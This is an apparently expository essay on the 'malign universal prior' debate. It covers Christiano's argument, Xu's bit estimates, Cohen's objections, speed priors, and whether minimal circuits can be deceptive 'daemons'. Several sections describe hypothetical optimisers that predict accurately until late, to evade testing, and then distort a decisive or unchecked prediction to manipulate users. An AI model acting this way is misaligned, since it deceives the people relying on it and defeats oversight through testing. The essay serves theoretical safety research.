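Let p be the universal prior, and let q be the distribution of the sequences that people actually feed into important uses of p, weighted by importance. Suppose that the agents manage to predict according to q, and that their programs start with a combined weight w. After data x, their posterior weight is w × q(x)/p(x). In bits, it has changed by the logarithm of q(x)/p(x), and for data drawn from q,

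$$\mathbf{E}_q\!\left[\log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \ge 0$$

This holds for any two distributions, because no forecast of data drawn from q has a better expected logarithmic score than q itself. So the agents' weight can only rise on average across the places where people use the prior for something important.

The words "on average" matter here. Suppose there are four equally important spots with different data sequences, and the agents give each sequence a probability of 1/4. Wherever they are tested, they lose two bits compared with an honest program written for that spot. The honest program fails completely at the other three, but this doesn't matter to someone at the spot it describes. However, it also needs bits to specify that spot. The agents win if the bits they need for their universe, their reading rule and their spread of guesses total less than the honest program's length.

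The inequality also assumes that the agents know q. A real civilisation would make mistakes about what people elsewhere observe, and every mistake would lower its weight.

Christiano thought the agents would start with a very large weight. Among the parts of the universal prior that do anything interesting, he put their share at more than one in a million or one in a billion (20 or 30 bits). He concluded that they are probably the largest part of the mixture, "perhaps by far", whenever someone uses it for a meaningful decision. This is a judgement about magnitudes and doesn't follow from the inequality.

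Once the agents dominate the mixture at some spot, they can steer its predictions there. Christiano expects that some would predict accurately forever, but that most would have an agenda and eventually distort a prediction to advance it. The distortion would reduce their weight but give them influence over the person who relies on the prediction.

### Xu's 16 bytes and the megabyte

Xu tried to quantify the argument using the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a square grid is either alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. His estimate has three parts.

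| What the program must specify | Xu's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | The shortest program he found, in a language that suits it |
| A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | A guess that an 8-by-8 square is enough |
| A rule for reading bits that the agents can control | 2 bytes | A guess |
| Total | About 16 bytes | Plausible range: 10 to 1,000 bytes |

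Only the first of these figures comes from existing programs. People competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest size because the agents can concentrate on people whose universal machine happens to describe the agents' universe briefly. A friend of his estimated that the 6-byte program contains about 4 bytes of information.

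The figure for the starting pattern is much weaker. Its eight bytes describe a square of 64 cells, at one bit per cell. Xu points to a pattern of ten cells that grows forever, and to one of 12 cells that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. But a pattern that evolves into a civilisation capable of working out its own physics would have to do far more than copy itself, and nobody knows how large it would need to be. The reading rule takes only two bytes because Xu assumes that the cell to be read is extremely easy to specify.

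Sixteen bytes are 128 bits, so a single program of that length has a weight of 2^-128, far below Christiano's one in a million. But Christiano's figure is the agents' share of whatever in the prior is interesting, while Xu's is the length of one program written from scratch. The prior adds up the weights of all the programs that work. If one in a million of the 8-by-8 patterns led to suitable agents, all those patterns together would count as about 20 bits of program length, instead of 64 for a single pattern.

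Xu then compares the 16 bytes with the information in the data. When someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, the data will already show that the prior is in use, that the decision is important and which universal machine defines the prior. Most programs don't simulate universes, most universes have no observers, few observers would ever use such a prior, and few of their decisions matter. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte (a million bytes) to single out such a situation. Any program that fits the data must then be at least that long. Specifying a universe with agents in it takes only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves nearly the whole megabyte to specify properties that make the agents likely to care about this decision. Xu concedes that the estimate may reason in the wrong order.

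The comparison makes it hard to argue that a universe full of agents is too complicated to matter, since the universe itself may account for a tiny part of the total. It doesn't show that the agents' program is shorter than the honest one, which also has to fit that megabyte of data. A difference of only 20 bits (two and a half bytes) would give the shorter program a million times the weight of the other. To tell which program is shorter, we would have to estimate lengths of about a megabyte to within a few parts in a million.

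One reviewer of Xu's post made a similar complaint about the whole debate. In the reviewer's view, the important quantities are the number of universes of interested agents among programs up to a certain length, and the number of users of the prior to compete over. Verbal arguments can't settle these numbers, and the reviewer found that none of the objections Xu discusses addresses them.

### Why the deceit adds nothing to the program

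An obvious objection is that malign programs must be longer than honest ones, so the universal prior would always favour the honest ones. A program that predicts correctly for N bits and then does something else seems to need all the code of the correct predictor, plus the value of N, plus instructions for what to do afterwards.

The objection holds for some programs. In the toy mixture of four programs, switcher is four bits longer than alternator because its code has to specify when to stop alternating. If malign programs were honest programs with a betrayal added at the end, the honest ones would always have more weight.

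Xu replies that in Christiano's argument the betrayal comes from the agents who evolve in the simulated world, not from code written to produce it. The agents work out that they will have more influence if they first predict well and later distort a prediction. Similarly, a full program for the Game of Life takes a few lines, none of which specifies the patterns that travel across the grid when it runs. The program would be the same length if the agents decided to stay honest forever, and forcing them to stay honest would require extra code.

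Switcher also needs bits to specify the number of steps before it changes its behaviour. The agents' program needs no extra bits for this, because the agents can choose when to act by looking at the situation they are predicting and recognising when someone is about to rely on the answer.

Even with this reply, the strategy carries some penalty, because only some simulated civilisations will pursue it. The reply also doesn't settle the main comparison, which is between the agents' program and one that models the camera or the typist directly. The two programs have completely different code, and either could be shorter.

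### How much betrayal a lead can pay for

Suppose that the agents have won this comparison and have k bits more posterior weight than the honest program, or 2^k times as much. If the honest program gave the next observed bit a probability of h and the agents gave it a, then their lead becomes

$$k_{\text{new}} = k - \log_2 \frac{h}{a}$$

The agents can therefore lose about k bits of logarithmic score, relative to the honest program, before their lead is gone.

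If k = 20, the agents start with about a million times the weight of the honest program. Suppose the honest program gives the true next bit a probability of 99%, and the agents, who want people to expect the opposite, give it 1%. When the true bit arrives, the agents lose log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, relative to the honest program. If they keep doing this, and only these two hypotheses matter, the mixture changes as follows.

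| Distorted prediction | Agents' lead beforehand, in bits | Agents' weight relative to the honest program | Probability the mixture gives to the true bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1.0% |
| Second | 13.4 | 10,592 to 1 | 1.0% |
| Third | 6.7 | 107 to 1 | 1.9% |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 1.08 to 1 | 48% |

The agents get three predictions almost exactly as they want them. On the fourth attempt the honest program has nearly half the weight, and after that it has almost all of it. If the agents told a bolder lie and gave the true bit a probability of one in a million, they would lose 19.9 bits, nearly their whole lead, on a single prediction.

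In the program form of the universal prior, each program prints definite bits, and a single wrong one eliminates it. Agents can still keep part of their lead after a false prediction because the lead belongs to a family of programs. These programs might, for instance, simulate the same universe but supply it with different coin flips from the input tape. The agents can use those coin flips to print the true bit in 1% of the family and the false bit in the rest. The observation then eliminates 99% of the family's weight, and the remaining 1% continues with a loss of only 6.6 bits.

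Subtle distortions use up far less of the agents' lead. Suppose the next bit is a fair coin flip and the agents shift its probability from 50% to 45%. They lose 0.15 bits if the outcome they played down occurs and gain 0.14 if it doesn't, so they lose about 0.007 bits on average. A 20-bit lead would last for nearly 2,800 such shifts on average. The average loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion, which fits the error bound on Solomonoff induction, since that bound limits the total squared error. When the honest program is 20 bits behind, the bound allows a total squared error of 6.9 from then on, which is about the total from 2,800 errors of 0.05.

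All this gives much less protection to a user who makes one decisive prediction. Taylor, who had discussed the problem with Christiano, describes such a case in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. A person is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room and will then write down an answer. Instead of waiting, the user has an inductor predict the answer from the data so far. If agents control the prediction, they can replace the answer with a manipulative message.

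The real answer arrives a year later and may eliminate the agents from the mixture, but by then people have read the message and perhaps acted on it. The agents need hardly any lead for a single betrayal like this. With k = 3, they have eight times the weight of the honest program, so a message drawn from the mixture is theirs with probability 8/9. A larger lead helps them mainly if they want to distort predictions repeatedly or if the user takes precautions. In the discussion below Xu's post, one participant estimated that a safeguard based on confidence thresholds stops working once the honest hypothesis is more than about 30 bits behind, because malign hypotheses then have over 99.9999999% of the weight.

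A long period of testing doesn't necessarily help either. A commenter on Taylor's post observed that a malicious hypothesis loses weight each time its prediction differs from the correct one and the outcome is observed. Its designers would therefore have it predict correctly until late enough that the testing would not catch it.

Another reviewer of Xu's post was more optimistic and argued that agents become a problem only under particular conditions, such as when the predictions affect the data. Solomonoff induction's error guarantee means agents can't distort predictions indefinitely without losing their influence. The guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains a working Solomonoff inductor and depends on its output, because such a world isn't computable.

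A reply in the same discussion pointed out a simpler gap, which is that some important decisions never produce feedback. If people act on a prediction and never learn the correct answer, no observed bit lowers the agents' weight, and k stays at 20. Agents who can recognise such decisions could distort only the predictions used for them and predict everything else accurately.

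## The dispute over whether such programs outweigh honest ones, 2018–2021

In a 2016 essay, Christiano claimed that the agents would outweigh the honest program, but he gave only rough magnitudes. Between 2018 and 2021, several people tried to check the claim by estimating how many bits each kind of program needs. Most of the debate took place on the online forum LessWrong, where the posts are tagged *malign prior arguments*.

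### A ledger in bits

An honest program has to specify the laws of physics and the location and encoding of the sensor. It also has to specify the random events that those laws leave open, such as the outcomes of quantum measurements, because they affect which planets form and who lives there. In 2020, a writer who goes by interstice guessed that the laws take a few hundred bits and the whole description more than 10,000.

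The agents' program needs bits to specify a simple universe and an output channel that the inhabitants can control. It loses a few more bits because only some civilisations will try to use the channel. Those that do must also guess which sequence to imitate.

Suppose the agents draw their guesses from the universal prior but keep only the sequences that someone uses the prior to predict for an important decision. Let H be the length of the honest program for our sequence, and let 2^-A be the share of the prior's weight that falls on such important sequences. If ours is one of them, the agents guess it with probability

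$$\frac{2^{-H}}{2^{-A}} = 2^{-(H-A)}$$

so the guess takes H − A bits instead of H. The saving, A, is the anthropic update. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* takes up this update before any other problem with Solomonoff induction.

Part of the saving, interstice pointed out, comes from the agents ignoring every planet where life never develops. If one planet in a trillion has life, that saves 40 bits. Christiano noted that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other spots on Earth but no simpler to locate. He put the benefit of knowing this at about the logarithm of a quadrillion, or 50 bits.

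The ledger below uses invented numbers, apart from the rough size of the honest total.

| Entry | Honest program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 300 | |
| Random history | 9,000 | |
| Location and encoding of the sensor | 700 | |
| Simple universe with life | | 50 |
| Output channel that the inhabitants control | | 150 |
| Chance that they try | | 10 |
| Guess at the sequence, before the anthropic update | | 10,000 |
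| Anthropic update | | −300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,910 |

With these numbers, the agents are ahead of the honest program by 90 bits, a factor of about 10^27. The honest program's 10,000 bits appear in both columns, so they cancel. The agents therefore win if the anthropic update, here 300 bits, is larger than the total bits for their universe, their channel and the chance that they try, here 210.

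The output channel is the largest of those three terms. If it takes 250 bits instead of 150, the agents' net total is ten bits higher than the honest program's, and they have about a thousandth of its weight. Reducing the anthropic update from 300 bits to 200 has the same effect.

One participant in the 2018 discussion compared the share of the prior's weight that agents control with the share that corresponds to important uses of Solomonoff induction. In the ledger, these shares are 2^-210 and 2^-300 respectively. The participant expected the agents' share to be much larger, which is the condition for them to win, but set aside the limits on the agents' computing power.

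### Awkward channels and expensive simulations

In 2018 a writer called X4vier offered several objections to Christiano's argument, describing them as weak. One was that the agents' output channel would be unnatural, because most simple rules for reading output start at the beginning of time.

Christiano replied that the honest program has the same problem, since nobody had built a camera at the beginning of time either. He compared the channels that agents can control with a channel that reads a particular camera, and found it hard to see how the camera channel could be simpler. X4vier accepted the comparison but pointed out that equal complexity was not enough for Christiano's argument. Nearly all the complexity of the honest program comes from specifying where its data enter, so the argument works only if agents somehow avoid most of that complexity.

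Christiano gave two reasons why programs containing agents would outweigh honest ones. Agents can use whichever channel is least awkward, whereas an honest program has to read the one camera that produced the data. Agents also get the anthropic update, and can focus on important decisions without any code that defines "important". He thought the best honest program might also work by searching for important strings that someone is trying to predict, but it would have to specify that search in very few bits to compete.

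X4vier also objected that the agents might prefer to use their computing power for things they value directly. They would have to search other universes for important uses of Solomonoff induction, and might also have to simulate their own universe to find its likely output channels.

Christiano answered that the agents can do the calculation once and broadcast the result over many channels. To find the channels, they mainly need a simple model of their own physics. If this is too hard in 90% of universes, the remaining 10% are enough, with a penalty of about three bits. Small universes may lack the computing power, but the largest 1% could do the computing for them if some of their inhabitants care about small universes.

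Christiano conceded more about the computation that accurate prediction requires. What a camera records depends on countless accidents of history, and an exact simulation of that history might predict the data much better than an approximation. Agents without enough computing power for the exact simulation would then lose weight as the data come in. He accepted that the true universal prior, conditioned on real data, could be benign for this reason. He didn't think this would protect an AI that merely reasons about the prior, because such an AI can't tell an exact history from a good imitation any better than the agents can.

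Another participant raised a more technical version of the objection. Agents need fairly little computation to rule out laws of physics that can't support life. It is much harder for them to find out which random histories lead to people who use Solomonoff induction for something important, because in general they have to run each history to see. This resembles the halting problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. More computing power would help, but the participant suspected that the output channel would also be harder to find in universes with more of it.

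The objection bears on the anthropic update, a large entry in the ledger. If agents can select the right kind of physics but not the right kind of history, the update includes only the bits saved by selecting the physics. If that reduced the update from 300 bits to 100, the agents in the ledger would be 110 bits behind. Christiano's reply about broadcasting explains how they could use a result with few resources, but it doesn't show that they would have enough resources to find it.

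### Rival civilisations

X4vier still objected that each civilisation would gain very little, because many others, in universes about as simple as its own, would compete to influence the same predictions with opposite aims.

Christiano thought this objection undermined itself. If few agents manipulate the prior, the honest programs have most of the weight and a new manipulator can gain a lot of influence. If the returns are low because there are already many manipulators, the prior is malign. He concluded that competition limits manipulation only once manipulators have a large majority of the weight.

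Suppose manipulators together have as much weight as the honest program. A newcomer with that same weight would get a third of the total. If a third of the influence is worth the effort, the newcomer joins, and the honest share falls from a half to a third. Manipulators keep joining until another entrant's share is no longer worth the effort. So Christiano's conclusion depends on manipulation taking little effort relative to what the influence is worth, which X4vier had questioned on the grounds of computing power.

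Manipulators pushing in opposite directions don't necessarily restore an honest forecast. If the honest program gives rain a probability of 99%, and two equally weighted groups of agents give it 99.9% and 0.1%, the two groups together give 50%. Their distortions would cancel only if their average happened to equal the honest probability.

Christiano also expected rival civilisations to agree to use their influence for compromise values, although he called this a minority view. They could do so through acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate predict each other's decisions and each carry out their part of a deal. A sceptic asked for a model in which such deals arise among all the programs of some simple language, rather than among programs chosen because they trade. Most would-be traders might be dealing with partners who don't exist. Another participant cited a theorem by the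 mathematician Andrew Critch. As the participant remembered it, the theorem shows that two programs that can read each other's code can often prove enough about each other to cooperate without running each other in full. This shows that suitable programs can cooperate, but not that such cooperation is common.

The disagreement about trade matters more for what manipulators would do with their influence than for whether they would have it. One commenter argued that pooling adds little weight anyway, because a large fixed share of any string's weight comes from its single shortest program. X4vier agreed with Christiano by the end of their exchange. The sceptic about trade conceded only that it belonged among the arcane possibilities.

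### Naming what is important

Vlad Mikulik clarified the argument in a July 2018 post, pointing out that if programs containing agents make up most of the weight of a string S, the prior no longer gives meaningful information about the universe that S comes from. He thought this was true even though he couldn't tell whether the agents would favour S or another string.

A commenter on his post proposed a way for honest programs to outweigh dishonest ones. If predicting S is useful to many people, there should be a simple reason why. A program could use that reason to compute S directly, without agents who first evolve and then decide what they want.

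Christiano asked how many bits it would take to specify that people's predictions of S, using a particular universal prior, are very important. The program would have to refer to whichever prior the people in that world use. If it spelled the prior out, the choice among possible languages alone would take too many bits. He thought it would probably take fewer bits to specify an arbitrary feature of a rich universe that life can control, even after adding the bits lost because life controls only some such features. But he said he might be wrong, and agreed that "the entire game is in the constants".

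The commenter replied that predicting a string matters only if the string comes from a simple process, because complicated processes are rare and so less useful to predict. In response, Christiano brought up the robot's camera, which matters a great deal and is as hard to locate as anything else on Earth. That seems a good answer to the claim that importance implies simplicity, but it doesn't settle how long a definition of importance would be, which neither side estimated in 2018.

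### The lexical update

In January 2020, interstice split the anthropic update into two parts. The importance update is the saving from considering only places where someone uses a universal prior for important decisions. The lexical update is the saving from knowing which version of the prior they use.

The prior has many versions because people can define it with different universal machines. Suppose people on Earth use a machine U′. A program for U′ that searches for "people who rely on this prior" has to contain a description of U′, but the agents' program can leave this out. The agents' universe has a large weight only because its physics is simple in the language of U′. Once the agents have worked out their physics, they can see which languages describe it briefly and target people who use those languages.

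At first interstice thought this advantage cancels out. Let U be the machine on which our universe is simple. Agents from a universe that is simple on U′ would want to influence other universes that are simple on U′, so they would be less interested in ours. The harder it is to describe U in terms of U′, the fewer of them would try. The bits lost this way, interstice argued, would on average equal the bits saved by knowing U′.

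Christiano replied that he still tentatively believed in the lexical update. He argued that the honest program also has to specify our universe in the language of U′, so the same complexity penalty applies to it. He also found it hard to define a "real" measure of simplicity separate from the one people use to predict.

In response interstice redid the calculation. Let Q(U, U′) be a list of the places where people use U′ as their prior, weighted by how much they affect programs that are short on U. Assume, generously to the honest side, that a short program can produce this list. Measured on U′, the two routes to our data then need the following numbers of bits:

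$$\text{direct program: } K(U) + K(U') + K(\text{us} \mid Q(U,U'))$$

$$\text{agents: } K(U) + K(\text{us} \mid Q(U,U'))$$

The direct program uses K(U) and K(U′) bits to specify the two machines for the list-making program, and then picks us out of the list. The agents' motive to influence programs that are short when written for U takes K(U) bits to specify. The agents already know about U′, so they save K(U′) bits, the length of a description of the machine in its own language. If that description is 100 bits long, the lexical update is also 100 bits.

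This persuaded interstice, who added a note at the top of the post saying that the lexical update was real after all. The two now agreed on the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how briefly a machine can describe itself and on whether agents can identify the right machine from their physics.

### Cohen's objection that the agents cannot aim

The AI researcher Michael Cohen published the most detailed objection in 2021. He considered a Turing machine with an input tape that supplies random bits, several work tapes that hold the calculation, and an output tape that receives the predictions. A simulated universe is a pattern on the work tapes. The machine writes on the output tape but never reads it, so nothing on that tape can affect the simulated universe.

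The inhabitants could therefore understand their physics completely and still have no evidence about when the machine writes a bit, or which bit it writes. In Cohen's example, the machine has ten internal states and reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes, which gives 80 possible situations. In each one it can write 0, write 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. If all the rules are equally likely, the inhabitants' intelligence doesn't help them guess the right one.

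Christiano had suggested that agents would write their messages in places that are easy to describe. Cohen replied that the rules for writing output are independent of the rules that run the universe, so a place that looks special to its inhabitants needn't have any special connection to the output. He added that such a place is an especially unlikely source if the program has a large posterior weight, because a much simpler program could probably print output from a simple spot without simulating a civilisation. So the inhabitants should expect the output to reflect complicated features of their world. Changing those features would take a lot of resources, and the rest of their society would care about them too.

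Cohen thought the inhabitants could infer only that, if someone is running their universe to make predictions, its output must have matched the data so far, or the simulation would have ended. Their best policy is then to carry on as normal, because distorting a prediction would end the simulation and kill them. He expected far more of them to support keeping the simulation going than ending it for a small chance of influencing another world.

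Cohen also objected to Christiano's treating each uncertain choice as a loss of only a few bits. In Christiano's argument, a civilisation that is unsure about its output channel can guess, and we lose only the bits needed to select the civilisations that guessed correctly. But sensible agents don't guess and then act as if the guess were certain. Someone choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1, for example, doesn't flip a coin to decide what the gamble will pay and then choose as if that were known. Cohen argued that if sensible behaviour has to be overridden at every step, for a few bits each time, the argument depends little on the agents' rationality, and writing the desired behaviour into the program would take fewer bits.

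### Christiano's reply on controllable channels

Christiano agreed that the inhabitants can't know the output rule, but argued that they don't have to, because the honest program also needs an unlikely rule. In a universe with fixed physics, most possible output rules produce garbage. A tiny share, say 2^-1000, read a particular camera on Earth. Perhaps 2^-600 read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could arrange. With these arbitrary numbers, the rules that read the highest-energy events have 2^400 times the weight of those that read the camera.

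The civilisation can also ignore the rules it cannot influence and satisfy many of the others at once. It could write its message in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, send it with extremely energetic particles, or build a quadrillion cameras that all record it. Each additional method makes it more likely that the actual rule reads the message.

Christiano illustrated the comparison with a universe that runs on the Game of Life. There, the data from an old camera might be in the magnetisation of part of a hard drive, which is itself a complicated pattern of cells moving through the grid, so a program needs a lot of extra code to read it. An advanced civilisation could instead put the same data into one cell over successive time steps, or near the small region where the universe's first live cells were. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule that outputs a camera's bits for which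 Christiano couldn't find a simpler rule that a sophisticated civilisation could control.

The unknown code for 0 and 1 didn't trouble him much, because it halves the chance of correct output both for the agents' message and for a rule that reads the camera. It also can't reverse only the final prediction. If the agents want a known sequence x to continue with a 1, and the rule swaps the two symbols, every bit comes out wrong. The data eliminate that program at once, so it never adds weight to x followed by 0.

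Christiano also rejected the idea that the inhabitants live in a simulation that will stop if they misbehave. He was considering channels that have not yet produced any output, just as an honest program for a camera produces none until someone builds the camera. He assumed, too, that people would reason about these universes without running them.

He thought the old camera had two small advantages. It comes earlier in history, and its world contains fewer interesting things, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read it" would find the camera more easily.

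Cohen had another objection to randomising. Buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1% cuts the expected cost to $1, but it also cuts the chance of getting the shoes to 1%. Christiano replied that influence over a prediction doesn't shrink in proportion. Agents with 1,000 times the weight of the honest program have 99.9% of the total, and if only half of them act, they still have 99.8%. This works while the lead is large, but agents who start with the same weight as the honest program and act with a probability of 1% end up with about 1% of the total.

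During the exchange Cohen conceded that the inhabitants are not completely ignorant. The output is probably simple relative to their world, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere makes the output more likely to contain that string. He still thought this gave them very little control. But Christiano's main reply requires only that their control exceed 2^-1000, or whatever share of the rules reads the camera. The reply seems to succeed against the claim that agents can't aim at all.

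### An honest program with the same advantage

Cohen's other main objection is that an honest program containing no agents could make the anthropic update too. It would run through possible universes, select the data streams that people predict with a universal prior to make important decisions, and sample from them according to their weight in the prior. If programming this search takes D bits, the honest total becomes D + H − A. The agents' total is still H − A plus the bits for their universe, their channel and the chance that they try.

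Now the anthropic update cancels as well. In the ledger above, the agents need 210 bits besides their guess at the sequence. If the search can be programmed in 150 bits, the honest program wins by 60 bits, even though the agents easily beat the plain physical model, but if the search needs 250 bits, the agents win by 40 bits.

Christiano had argued from the lexical update that D would be large, because the program has to describe the universal prior inside itself, and even a simple interpreter for a language is far longer than the simplest universes written in it. Cohen thought the agents' program would have a similar overhead. He reasoned that advanced life needs a universe capable of very general computation, so universes that organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as those that organise themselves into life. He accepted that people could reasonably have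 different intuitions about this.

Cohen then gave numbers. His ranges are 50% intervals for what his best estimates would become after an hour's thought on each.

| What the program must specify | Cohen's estimate, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet produced output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
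| They decide to imitate important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to distort a prediction later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| Direct program for the anthropic update | 30 | 18–100 |

On these estimates, the direct program wins by 66 bits. The largest entry is the guess about the output, so the result still depends heavily on the earlier dispute about aiming.

Christiano objected that the comparison was unequal, because Cohen let the honest program search across universes but made the agents depend on one universe and one lucky guess. The agents' program could also search many universes, looking for a pattern that some civilisation made in order to be found. This search would replace the first three entries, which total 76 bits. Christiano thought it extremely likely that such a pattern is easier to specify than an important prediction.

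Cohen agreed that a search of this kind would save many bits, and he lowered his estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25. He tentatively guessed that a search for deliberate messages and a search for important predictions differ by only 8 to 15 bits. If the search for messages is the simpler of the two, it takes 15 to 22 bits. Adding the 20 bits for the agents' two decisions gives 35 to 42, so the direct program's lead falls from 66 bits to between 5 and 12.

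Christiano questioned those 20 bits as well. They imply that only about one civilisation in a million imitates important sequences and later distorts a prediction, a rate he found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". He also argued that a search for deliberate messages mostly avoids the 15 bits for the decision to imitate, since the patterns it finds would usually be deliberate. Without those 15 bits, the agents need 20 to 27 bits and lead by 3 to 10.

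Christiano and Cohen didn't settle the dispute. Christiano thought the comparison overwhelmingly favoured the agents, but was less sure whether any sophisticated civilisation would want to influence the predictions. Cohen still doubted that a civilisation's messages are much easier to specify than the predictions it wants to influence. Neither wrote either search program. On Cohen's revised figures, a change of universal machine could easily reverse the result.

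## Whether penalising computation removes the agents, 2018–2019

Christiano and Cohen compared only the lengths of programs, so the enormous running time of the agents' program didn't count against it. A speed prior would penalise the program for it, but whether the penalty would be large enough to remove the agents depends on how fast it grows with running time.

### A logarithmic penalty and a proportional one

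Suppose, for illustration, that the agents' program takes 10^120 steps to print the data. Under the Kt prior, each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit of program length. Reaching 10^120 steps takes about 399 doublings, so running the whole history of the agents' universe adds about 399 bits. Running it a thousand times longer would add only about ten more.

A fast predictor that finishes in 10^15 steps, or about 50 doublings, saves 349 bits on running time. But it can't derive facts about our world from simple laws in that time, so it has to store many of them. Suppose this makes it a million bits longer than the agents' program.

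| | Agents' program | Fast predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Running time in steps | 10^120 | 10^15 |
| Extra length in bits | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Time penalty, one bit per doubling | 399 | 50 |
| Extra length plus this penalty | 399 | 1,000,050 |
| Time penalty, one bit per billion steps | 10^111 | 1,000,000 |
| Extra length plus this penalty | 10^111 | 2,000,000 |

With a penalty of one bit per doubling of running time, the agents are still ahead by 999,651 bits. Their program would have to run 2^1,000,000 times as long as the fast one to lose a lead of a million bits. Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises the agents even less, because it treats an extra bit of length as equal to two doublings, so the 349 doublings offset only about 174 bits.

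A logarithmic penalty could still change the result if the agents' lead is small. An honest program that simulates our own universe is also slow. If it needs 10^120 steps and the agents' program needs 10^140, the penalty reduces the agents' lead by 66 bits. Their 90-bit lead in the earlier ledger would fall to 24 bits, and the lead of 3 to 10 bits that they had after Christiano's last objection to Cohen's figures would be reversed. But nobody knows which program is slower, and a simple universe may take fewer steps to simulate than ours.

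A penalty proportional to running time gives a different result. At one bit per billion steps, the agents' universe incurs a penalty of 10^111 bits, so the fast predictor easily outweighs it. It would do so even at one bit per 10^113 steps.

However, the proportional penalty makes the accuracy guarantee much weaker. Under the Kt prior, the number of errors allowed on a deterministic sequence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose instead that the penalty is one bit per billion steps, and that the best program takes a million steps for each bit it prints. Its weight then halves every thousand bits. Since each error at least halves the weight of the data, the same calculation now allows one error in every thousand predictions, however long the sequence.

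In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers only the logarithmic penalty. He thinks it might reduce the agents' weight, because they must do so much before they can predict anything. But he also thinks a universe with very fast agents might still dominate.

A reviewer of Xu's post was more pessimistic. The reviewer thought a powerful AI couldn't simulate other universes precisely but could still reason about which kinds of simple universe produce civilisations and what those civilisations would want. It might then conclude that one of those civilisations is producing its observations. If that is possible, the 399-bit figure is too high, because fairly short reasoning replaces the 10^120 steps.

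### Searching for an answer or storing it

A time penalty also affects programs that are optimisers, because searching takes time. In July 2018 the AI researcher Abram Demski argued in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* that a speed prior gives such a program no advantage over one that contains the answer. He called the argument "very fake" and hoped it might inspire some real mathematics.

Demski assumes that a program can be intelligent in only two ways. It can try possibilities one after another, or it can contain knowledge that narrows the search, with each bit halving the time needed. If the right answer is one of 2^60 possibilities, a program can store it in 60 bits and take almost no time, or try every possibility in about 2^60 steps, which also count as 60 bits under the Kt prior. With 20 bits of knowledge, the search takes about 2^40 steps, and the total is still 60 bits.

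The searching programs also need code to search and to recognise the right answer, so an optimiser has at most as much weight as the program that stores what the optimiser would find. Demski admitted that "at most equally likely" may be a rather sad conclusion. An agent with the same weight as the honest program would control half of the prediction.

The result also depends on how heavily the prior penalises length relative to time. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the 60 stored bits count as 120, while the full search still counts as 60. The search then has the lower total penalty if its code is shorter than 30 bits.

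Most of the comments on *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* disputed its assumption about intelligence. One commenter gave the example of linear equations whose unknowns are each 0 or 1. With 1,000 unknowns, trying every combination takes up to 2^1000 steps. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes about a billion steps, which the speed prior penalises as much as 30 bits of code. Its code is the same length for any number of unknowns. If that code is shorter than 970 bits, a program that solves the equations has more weight than one that stores the 1,000-bit solution.

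The same commenter found the assumption more plausible for problems with no known fast method, but doubted that intelligence is such a problem. If it were, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and brute force would be the only way to find one.

Another commenter tested Demski's assumption on humans. The human genome has about four billion bits, and the commenter generously put all the computation humanity has ever done at 10^36 steps, which adds 120 bits. On Demski's assumption, human work could then contain at most about four billion bits of successful selection. But 20 gigabytes of human writing, which is 160 billion bits, seems to contain at least 80 billion bits of selection, because if every other letter of a book is random, no choice of the remaining letters makes it a good book.

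Someone replied that the genome might contain a short learning program, and that short programs can produce output that looks highly selected. A species would be extremely unlikely to write 20 gigabytes of the letter "a" by chance, yet a few bits are enough to specify that behaviour, so the commenter's method of counting is unreliable. The reply doesn't support Demski's assumption, though, because a short program that learns quickly would reduce search time by far more than a factor of two per bit.

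Demski thought the most dangerous case was one where some kinds of intelligence don't look like search and we don't know all of them. An optimiser inside a hypothesis could then be smarter than the procedure that selected it. One commenter thought this case was the most likely.

### Can the smallest circuit be a daemon?

Christiano had asked a related question in May 2018, with a much harsher penalty on computation. *Open question* asks whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", meaning a consequentialist that predicts well for reasons of its own and may stop doing so when those reasons no longer apply. He asked this because he blamed "too much compute" for the daemons in Solomonoff induction, and suspected that they would not be a problem if one selected purely for computational efficiency.

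A boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, each of which computes a new bit from one or two others. It has no loops, so a calculation that repeats the same step a thousand times needs a thousand copies of the gates for that step. The number of gates therefore limits how much the circuit can store and how much work it can do. A circuit simulating 10^120 steps of a universe would need at least about that many gates. This excludes civilisations that evolve inside a hypothesis, but it doesn't exclude a circuit that is itself an optimiser.

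Christiano expected the smallest circuit to be safe because reasoning about motives takes gates. Suppose a daemon uses a million gates to predict and another 50,000 to work out whether predicting well serves its goals. Whenever the circuit does its job, those 50,000 gates output "yes", so we could replace them with a fixed "yes". The new circuit is smaller, predicts equally well and can never decide to stop. More generally, if a daemon solves the problem, it already contains a smaller circuit that solves it.

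This intuition is hard to prove, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. In the discussion, someone proposed that a circuit contains one if it optimises more than the problem requires. But suppose the task is to predict an agent whose actions are replaced by random ones 5% of the time. The smallest good predictor won't memorise the random actions, so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent does. It would therefore count as a daemon under this definition.

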